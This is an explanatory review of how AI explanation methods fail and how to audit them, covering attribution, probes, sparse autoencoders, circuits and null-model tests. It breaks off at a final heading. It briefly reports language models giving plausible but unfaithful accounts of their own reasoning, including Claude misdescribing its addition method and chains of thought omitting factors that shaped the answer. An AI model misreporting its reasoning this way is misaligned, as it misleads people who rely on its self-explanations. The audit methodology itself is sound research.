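# How explanations of AI systems fail, and how to audit them

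## What an explanation claims and the ways it can fail

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It uses explanation methods, which take a model, and usually one input, and return an account of the model's behaviour that a person can read. A bank might use one to tell an applicant which entries on a loan form counted against the application. A safety researcher might use another to find out why a language model refused a request. These methods are needed because a neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and nobody wrote down the rules those numbers encode. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's inner workings. Every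 explanation therefore leaves something out, and its readers need to know which conclusions still hold despite that.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by building models whose structure is itself the explanation, such as decision trees. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls this the intrinsic approach and contrasts it with post-hoc methods, which explain a model after its training. Industry mostly uses post-hoc methods. The intrinsic approach has also had disappointments. In some older language networks, "attention" weights seemed to show which words mattered, but the network had already combined information from different words before it applied the weights.

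### The families of method

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score that is supposed to show how much it contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as dividing the credit for a single prediction among the features. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP averages what a feature adds across many combinations of the other features. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income.

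Other methods examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes at one layer while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They usually support the claim by switching parts off, or replacing their values, and observing how the output changes.

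The remaining methods produce prose. A verbalizer is a language model that learns to describe another model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer alongside a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, but the researchers keep it readable by starting both models on ordinary text summaries and penalising drift. Finally, a language model can state its own reasons, either in a justification after the answer or in a "chain of thought", the steps it writes before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which such reasoning gave a valid path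 to the answer but omitted factors that had affected the answer.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve their goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model.

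Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a small case in which the three come apart. Researchers at the company, which develops the Claude language models, asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. Their trace of the network showed two paths working in parallel, one producing a rough size for the sum and the other its exact last digit. Claude's account was plausible, and by the evidence of the trace it was unfaithful. A child learning to add would still find it useful. Somebody trying to predict the model's mistakes would not, because a slip in carrying and a poor rough estimate produce different wrong answers. (The trace is an explanation too, and Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artifacts.)

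Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

The confusion also affects evaluation. One common test of attribution in image models checks whether the highest scores fall inside a box a person drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can get a perfect score while the model relies on something outside the box, so the test partly measures agreement with people. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) avoids this problem for verbalizers by separately scoring utility, confabulation (fluent claims that are false or that the evidence does not support) and writing quality.

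### What a failure regime is

A failure regime consists of a method, a claim that somebody draws from the method's output, and a condition under which the output no longer supports the claim. This is more exact than saying that a method "is unreliable", which is too vague to test.

Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between the baseline x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, all of it because of x. Gradient times input, a standard attribution score, is only about 0.034 at x = 1 because the curve has flattened out by then, so the score understates the input's contribution by a factor of about 29. At x = 0.1, the score is 0.303 against a true rise of 0.393, which is rough but usable. The method here is gradient times input, the claim is that the score measures the input's contribution relative to the baseline, and the condition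 under which the claim fails is saturation, meaning that the input sits where the curve is flat.

An explanation that fails under one claim can be correct under another. For example, the gradient at x = 1 correctly describes what a tiny further change in x would do. Sarpong and Commey treat dependence on the baseline similarly. In their view, changing the baseline changes the question, and the dependence counts as a failure only if the researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution.

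Some bad explanations are one-off errors that belong to no failure regime, and identifying them takes a lot of sorting. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained a language model to describe features inside a network, and a second language model graded the descriptions against reference labels. The researchers then read 100 descriptions that had received a zero. In about 43.5% of cases the reference label was poor, and in 11% the grader had made a mistake, so more than half of the apparent failures were not failures of the explanation. Another 18% concerned features active less than 0.001% of the time, which left too few examples to learn from. This is a failure regime because a user can check how often a feature is active before trusting its description. The remaining 27% or so were plain errors by the explaining model, which count as one-off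 errors unless somebody finds a condition they share.

An explanation can also look wrong because the model it explains is at fault. Madsen and colleagues recount the case of a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer, but whose automated hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience. An attribution method that gave "programming" the top score would be working correctly, and changing the explanation to look more sensible would hide the model's fault. Similarly, if two similar applicants receive very different explanations, the method may be noisy. But as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Why do explanations fail?*, the model's behavior may change abruptly between the two applicants, and then a faithful explanation has to change as well.

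### Four reasons an explanation fails

A regime states when a method fails. For the reasons, the clearest scheme comes from Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, who treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On their account an explanation e is a simplified stand-in for the model, and a good one gives the same answers as the model to a chosen set of questions, such as "what would the output be if this activation had another value?" Its error is the average gap

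L(e) = E[ D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where q ranges over the chosen questions and D measures the distance between two answers. The researcher also decides what sort of stand-in to allow: one score per feature, a linear probe, a circuit. Four things can then go wrong.

*Estimation error* comes from limited or noisy data. LIME randomly alters copies of the input, so two runs on the same loan application can rank income and debt differently.

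*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly. Sun discusses a fact-checking model whose verdict can depend on the name "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence. A list with one score per word cannot represent a match between two words.

*Non-identifiability* means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. One dictionary of features might separate speech from music while another blends them, and both might reconstruct the activations with the same accuracy. Circuit explanations have the same problem when either of two pathways is enough to produce a behaviour.

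The last kind is a *mismatch* between what the researcher measured and what the claim is about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through several examples, including a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | The stronger claim people draw |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is present in that layer | The model computes refusal there |
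| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Control over refusal on the prompts tested | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will hold against new attacks |
| Switching off a circuit changes a behaviour | An effect of that intervention on those prompts | The behaviour depends on this circuit and no other |
| A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately | One workable dictionary of features | These are the concepts the model uses |

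In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. Few papers state exactly what quantity they estimate, so the comparison depends on how the researchers classified verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the mismatch more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, but a reader who takes the verbs at face value will still often believe too much.

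The four kinds of failure need different repairs. More data reduces only estimation error. Allowing richer explanations fixes misspecification but worsens non-identifiability, because more explanations then fit equally well. Choosing between explanations that fit equally well requires a question on which they differ or grounds for excluding one of them. A mismatch requires a different experiment or a weaker claim. The saturated gradient above is a mismatch because it was the exact answer to a different question.

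### Failures of the system and failures in the reading

Méloux and colleagues set aside studies of what people understand, which leaves out many of the ways explanations fail. In the broader typology of Bove and colleagues, an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the method gives a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly.

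System failures fall into two groups. An explanation is *misleading* when the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Explanations are *contradictory* when parts of one explanation conflict, when one method treats similar cases differently, or when two methods disagree about the same case. Failures can also occur on the user's side, even if the system works as designed. The format may be wrong for the user. Doctors at a design workshop for a diagnostic tool, for example, said they would have preferred alternative hypotheses to the tool's feature scores. The content may contradict what an expert knows, and the expert may then reject a correct prediction. Cognitive biases can also affect users' judgment. People trust a system more when it offers an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality, and they find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones.

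An explanation's faithfulness and the reader's understanding of it need separate checks. Technical tests cannot reveal that a loan applicant has read a score as advice, and an applicant's satisfaction is not evidence that the score was faithful. The same error can also arise in either the explanation or the reader's interpretation. Sarpong and Commey found claims in published applied papers that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of the feature's score. No standard attribution method supports this without strong extra assumptions. A provider that includes this statement in an explanation is making a false claim. If the provider gives only the score, the applicant may still infer it, and a better algorithm will not prevent that mistake.

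Bove and colleagues' typology is too generous to the system in treating methods defined by an explicit formula, including gradients, as faithful by design. The saturated curve shows that a correctly computed formula can still fail to support the claim attached to it. The typology also counts a wrong prediction as an explanation failure. It seems better to keep the two separate, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction is often the most valuable kind.

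### Auditing a model and auditing its explanations

"Auditing" has two meanings in this field, and the more common is using explanations to examine a model. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the model before its release, their verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it was persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found prompts in the training data that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies in other languages.

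An audit of explanations, the subject here, tests the explanation method itself. The auditor asks whether an output of this method, on this model and in these conditions, supports the claim someone wants to base on it. A wrong description can help an audit of the model by leading to a real fault, but it would still fail an audit of explanations. The malformed training data were real whether or not the verbalizer had described the activations correctly, and its descriptions sometimes contain demonstrably false claims about the input.

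The difference matters most when a search finds nothing. A lead can be checked by other means, as the Russian one was. But if a developer reports that its tools found no hidden goal in a model, there is no lead to check, and the report is only as reliable as the tools' known ability to reveal such a goal when one exists. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets a comparable standard for using explanations to debug models. It requires a stable component, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

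## Explanations found where there is nothing to explain

To test an explanation method for false positives, a researcher can apply it to a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question, such as a network with random weights. The whole method is run exactly as it would be on a real model. If it still returns an explanation of the usual quality, a similar explanation of a real model is poor evidence that the mechanism exists there.

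The test is nicknamed after a dead salmon that Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put in a brain scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using a kind of analysis common at the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. Such an analysis tests each of about 130,000 small cubes of the brain separately. If each test gives a false alarm once in a thousand times, about 130 cubes will seem to respond by chance. Corrections for running many tests already existed, but neuroscientists often left them out. The work was a conference poster that bloggers made famous, as Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* recounts.

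*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" only for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation of a system that contains no relevant mechanism. Researchers have reported such cases for feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and other causal analyses.

### Saliency maps and random weights

The best-known early example in AI concerns saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new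 images. If the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it traces the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that has no access to the classifier. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after randomisation because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. But the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original ones, which someone judging the picture by eye could easily miss.

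These verdicts depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that mattered to each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed. When a picture contains a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both yield the bird's outline. The test then cannot show whether the maps match because the method ignores the network or because the picture has only one thing to highlight. The 2018 failures therefore show that guided backpropagation can fail on certain data, not that its maps are always independent of the model.

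### Sentiment in a random language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration with BERT, a long-studied language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, and ran two ordinary analyses. First, they correlated the main directions of variation in the activations at each layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Second, they trained a probe on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

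The correlations were not corrected for multiple comparisons, which is the same mistake as in the salmon example. At a threshold of 0.05, about one unrelated direction in twenty will pass by chance, so 200 comparisons would give about ten false positives. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.00025 here, and correlations this weak would probably not pass.

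Such a correction would not remove the probe's result, because the probe's accuracy is not due to chance. A random network still gives the word "awful" the same starting vector every time, and its random layers scramble that vector without erasing it, so the probe can learn which scrambled patterns go with bad reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it came from the words and not from anything the network learned. The correlations are therefore an estimation error, while the probe is a case of mismatch between measurement and claim.

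### The null test step by step

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. This kind of control is called a computational null, and the test that uses it has four steps.

1. Choose a number T that measures how good an explanation is, such as the accuracy of a probe or the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record its score, T_obs.
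3. Build B control systems that keep the architecture but lack the mechanism. Run the whole method on each and record the scores.
4. Count the controls that score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network is one more draw from the same pool as the controls and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can return, since the 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. With 20 controls the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A single control that ties with the trained network raises p to 2/21, about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 controls the minimum is about 0.0099. The test controls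 the rate of false alarms for any number of controls, and adding more only gives the p-value finer steps.

Running the whole method on each control matters more than the number of controls. If a researcher probes twelve layers and reports the best one, each control must also get its best layer out of twelve. Otherwise, the best of twelve results is compared with single results. (The researcher could instead test each layer and apply a Bonferroni correction, but the threshold would drop to about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 controls to reach.) *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, states the general rule that a control must go through every selection rule and every data split of the real analysis. It also shows how to calculate how much a leaky control weakens the evidence. If a method picks the right answer from 100 options 90% of the time, and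 the control does so 1% of the time, the result favours the hypothesis by 90 to 1. If flaws in the procedure let the control succeed 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 9 to 1.

The BERT demonstration applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 controls each. It also repeated the sentiment task with 1,000 sentences and included the trained BERT. Probes on all of the trained model's layers did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the controls.

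Their third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The controls for this task kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. These results are consistent with the claim that the later layers add spatial information, but not with the claim that they build a map of the world from scratch, since most of what the probe reads was already in the word vectors.

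The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The later layers showed a growing advantage over the controls, though not a significant one. Individual words also reveal so much about a film review that a trained network has little room to do better.

### Which control answers which question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build a null besides randomising every weight. Some need at most one pass through the network. Each method destroys something different, so they are not interchangeable.

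| Control | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Does the finding require training at all? |
| One block of layers re-initialised | What that block learned | Did this block produce the finding, or was it there before? |
| Activations rotated at random | The link to particular neurons, and to what later layers read | Does the finding depend on the directions this network uses? |
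| Labels shuffled in the analysis | The link between inputs and labels | Would the method fit meaningless labels just as well? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned later | When in training did the finding appear? |

An unsuitable control can give false reassurance. The probe on random BERT would probably beat a shuffled-label control, because only the real labels are associated with particular words, so that control would have missed the spurious result. A random rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations, so an ordinary linear probe does about as well after it as before. Rotation is therefore nearly useless for checking a claim about probe accuracy, though it is useful for checking a claim about a single neuron.

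When an analysis intervenes on a network, the control also has to receive an equally strong intervention. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests claims about which internal directions affect a language model's explanations of itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers could recover the identity of a cue from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.95. Erasing the direction that carried it changed their measure of the explanation by only about 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did. Their decisive control was a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels, at the same point in the network and with edits of comparable size. In a different experiment, which swapped internal values between inputs, the edits to the controls were less than half as large as the edit to the cue. Those controls had almost no effect, but that may only be because their edits were smaller.

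### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

The problem is harder with sparse autoencoders because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. A common one is automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

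*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this score on random networks. The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on each trained model and on three randomised versions of it. One version had entirely new random weights, one kept the trained embeddings but randomised the other weights, and one was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they replaced each word's vector in the trained model with fresh noise every time the word occurred. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

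In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the noise control fell to near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in smaller models. Results were similar when the researchers used ten times as much data to train the autoencoders for some of the models. However, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained networks scored clearly better than randomised ones, on chess games and on single-layer language models.

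Such a score can hide an unfounded description, as one of their examples shows. A feature from a fully random version of the largest model was active on the letters "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in the name of the film character Tony Stark. A language model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The feature responded to a piece of text, and the language model added the idea of authority, which the random network could not have learned.

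A random network may have tidy features because text is already sparse. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, and arithmetic with random weights can preserve that sparsity. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concept strengths, most of them zero, and D packs them into fewer dimensions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the packing but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder can still exploit its sparsity. Heap and colleagues also found, in small simulations, that random networks could make their inputs look *more* sparse. They leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

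### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real networks. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

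The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. Under the same condition, BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variance. In this setting, good reconstruction is very weak evidence that the features are right.

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by fixing part of the autoencoder at random values. An autoencoder's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds back. One baseline froze the decoder, and another froze the encoder. A third used a "soft-frozen" decoder, which could change during training as long as each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

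| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing here measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing feature values can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training.

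The main comparison, in which random baselines "match" trained autoencoders, uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline in the table does well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons in two language models, the fully trained autoencoder had a statistically significant advantage at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. The language model was fully trained, unlike those of Heap and colleagues, so there was a lot to find in it. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when a feature should be active, which is what interpretability and probing scores depend on. Soft-frozen directions can also learn, because a vector with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have similarity 0.6 to some other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a similarity that high would almost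 never arise by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to another direction. Probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the directions' freedom to move explains only a little of the baselines' success. Freezing the encoder hurt interpretability far more, leaving only about 30% of the features with scores above 0.7.

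### Are the features at fault, or the metrics?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept all these numbers and blame the metrics. If a score cannot distinguish a good set of features from a poor one, a tie between two sets is no evidence that they are equally good. Both teams take roughly this position. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and Heap and colleagues say they have not shown that autoencoders learn nothing meaningful from trained models.

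There is good independent evidence that the metrics are weak. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite. One of them, which measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders on artificial data. Another got worse as training went on. Sparse probing did much better and followed the features' true quality fairly closely. But when the probe could use 16 features, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so two autoencoders can tie on probing and still differ a good deal in how many features they get right. Chanin also found that single runs of one-feature probing can't reliably resolve differences below about 0.035 on the same model and layer that Korznikov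 and colleagues used. The gap Korznikov and colleagues reported, between 0.69 and 0.72, is smaller than that, although they averaged over three runs.

This defence covers only part of the evidence. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against true features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model to edit. Weak metrics also cannot explain the recovery rates of 7 to 9%, because Korznikov and colleagues measured those directly against the known features. These rates come from artificial data in which features occur independently, so they may not carry over to a real model. A second artificial test with related features gave the same ordering, with TopK ahead and the rest well behind.

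If the scores are too weak to count against sparse autoencoders, as this defence holds, then a developer who reports an average interpretability of 0.9 has not yet given users a reason to believe the descriptions of the features.

A better measure can partly distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues looked at how many different words activated each feature. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still matched their descriptions well. Random networks produced almost no such features, so these features are evidence of something the trained network learned. A comparison with random networks cannot show whether the trained network uses them, or whether another set of features would describe it equally well.

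## Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour

An explanatory question is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest average error L(e). Researchers may agree beforehand to treat explanations as the same if they differ only in harmless ways, such as the order in which a dictionary lists its features. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, more data of the same kind will make the error estimates more precise but won't break the tie.

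*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. In *underspecification*, the observations are too limited to rule out many different explanations. This mostly affects methods that predict without intervening on the network's parts, such as attribution scores and probes, and the usual remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation. In *overdetermination*, several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour on their own. This mostly affects methods that switch parts off or replace their values, and the remedy is to ask more varied questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

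### Different scores for the same prediction

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows underspecification in feature attribution by comparing pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the two models' three top-scoring features differed in at least one place, and in 8% they had none in common. In one example, a person's sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A fairness audit would therefore flag possible sex discrimination only in the logistic regression. Both sets of scores may be faithful, since models can reach the same prediction by relying on different features.

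Different methods can also give conflicting scores for the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that six methods tested on four benchmarks had median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order. In a credit risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. The researchers advise against averaging the two rankings because this would produce a third that neither method supports.

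Some of this disagreement is noise, because LIME and SHAP's common sampling version both rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) therefore measures how much each method's scores vary on an unchanged input, as a reference point for comparing the two. Much of the rest arises because the methods compute different things, as gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey think it would be strange if those two agreed. In their view, disagreement is informative only between methods that explain the same output with the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs. Two methods can also share a mistake, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that their agreement cannot establish that either is faithful.

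### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so Y equals X.

Suppose an analyst switches off A by setting it to 0. B still carries the input, so Y still equals X. Switching off only B doesn't change Y either, so the analyst may conclude that neither node matters. A second analyst tests circuits in the usual way, by keeping the proposed circuit and switching off everything else. With only A left, the output is right every time, so this analyst reports that the behaviour runs through A. A third analyst keeps only B and reports, on equally good evidence, that the behaviour runs through B.

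Forcing a node to 1 distinguishes the candidate explanations. In the real network, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 for any input. The circuit containing only B omits A, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong whenever X is 0.

| | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | Y = X | Y = 1 | Y = 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Y = X | Y = 1 | Y = X |
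| Circuit with B only | Y = X | Y = X | Y = 1 |
| Circuit with both | Y = X | Y = 1 | Y = 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the real network in every column. An analyst who has tested only ordinary inputs can't tell the three circuits apart and should report all of them as possible. Further tests can only narrow this set, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates, especially if a pathway is redundant only in some contexts.

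### How many circuits a network can have

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations of trained networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 assignments of logic gates to its neurons. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons whose states matched it under intervention. They tested two algorithms and found matches for both, 159 in total.

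Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four gates. Counts from single-task networks may therefore exaggerate the ambiguity in language models, which learn many tasks.

However, there is direct evidence of ambiguity in a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a standard test called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components, that could do this with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a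 penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. Both chose the right name every time. The researchers also found a circuit of three connections, and they could still find other good circuits after removing any one of the three.

Earlier researchers had found backup components that take over when the main ones fail. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are different, because each does the task by itself, whether or not the other has failed. But their experiment set nearly all the model's connections to zero, which never happens in normal use. It shows that each circuit *can* do the task, but leaves open whether the intact model relies on it. The circuits also behave differently from A and B in the tiny network. Removing the first circuit left nearly all of the second in place,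 yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or some of the other connections interfere.

### What activation patching can show

Most evidence for circuits comes from activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The researcher first runs a clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but gives one component k the activation it had in the clean run. If S measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, the component's score is

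Δ(k) = S(corrupted run with k restored) − S(corrupted run).

The swap can also go the other way, inserting a corrupted value into the clean run. In the tiny network, with X = 1 as the clean input and X = 0 as the corrupted one, the two directions give opposite results for A. Restoring A to 1 in the corrupted run brings back the right output, so A gets full credit. Putting A's corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing, so A gets none. Both measurements are correct, but neither is enough by itself to locate the mechanism.

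The replacement value matters as much as the direction. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on *other* capital questions, the preference barely changed, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on that constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal encoded a particular answer, such as Paris.

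In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions. One, about *The Lion King*, has Simba as its intermediate step and Scar as its answer. Patching in the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba. Across three small models, this kind of swap worked for 28 of 32 questions, and it never worked with random neurons. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each change the answer alone. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also typically removed 85 to 92% of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

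*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two more ways to be misled. A corrupted prompt can push activations into a range the model does not normally use, which creates false effects. Measuring S with probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can also change which components look most important.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

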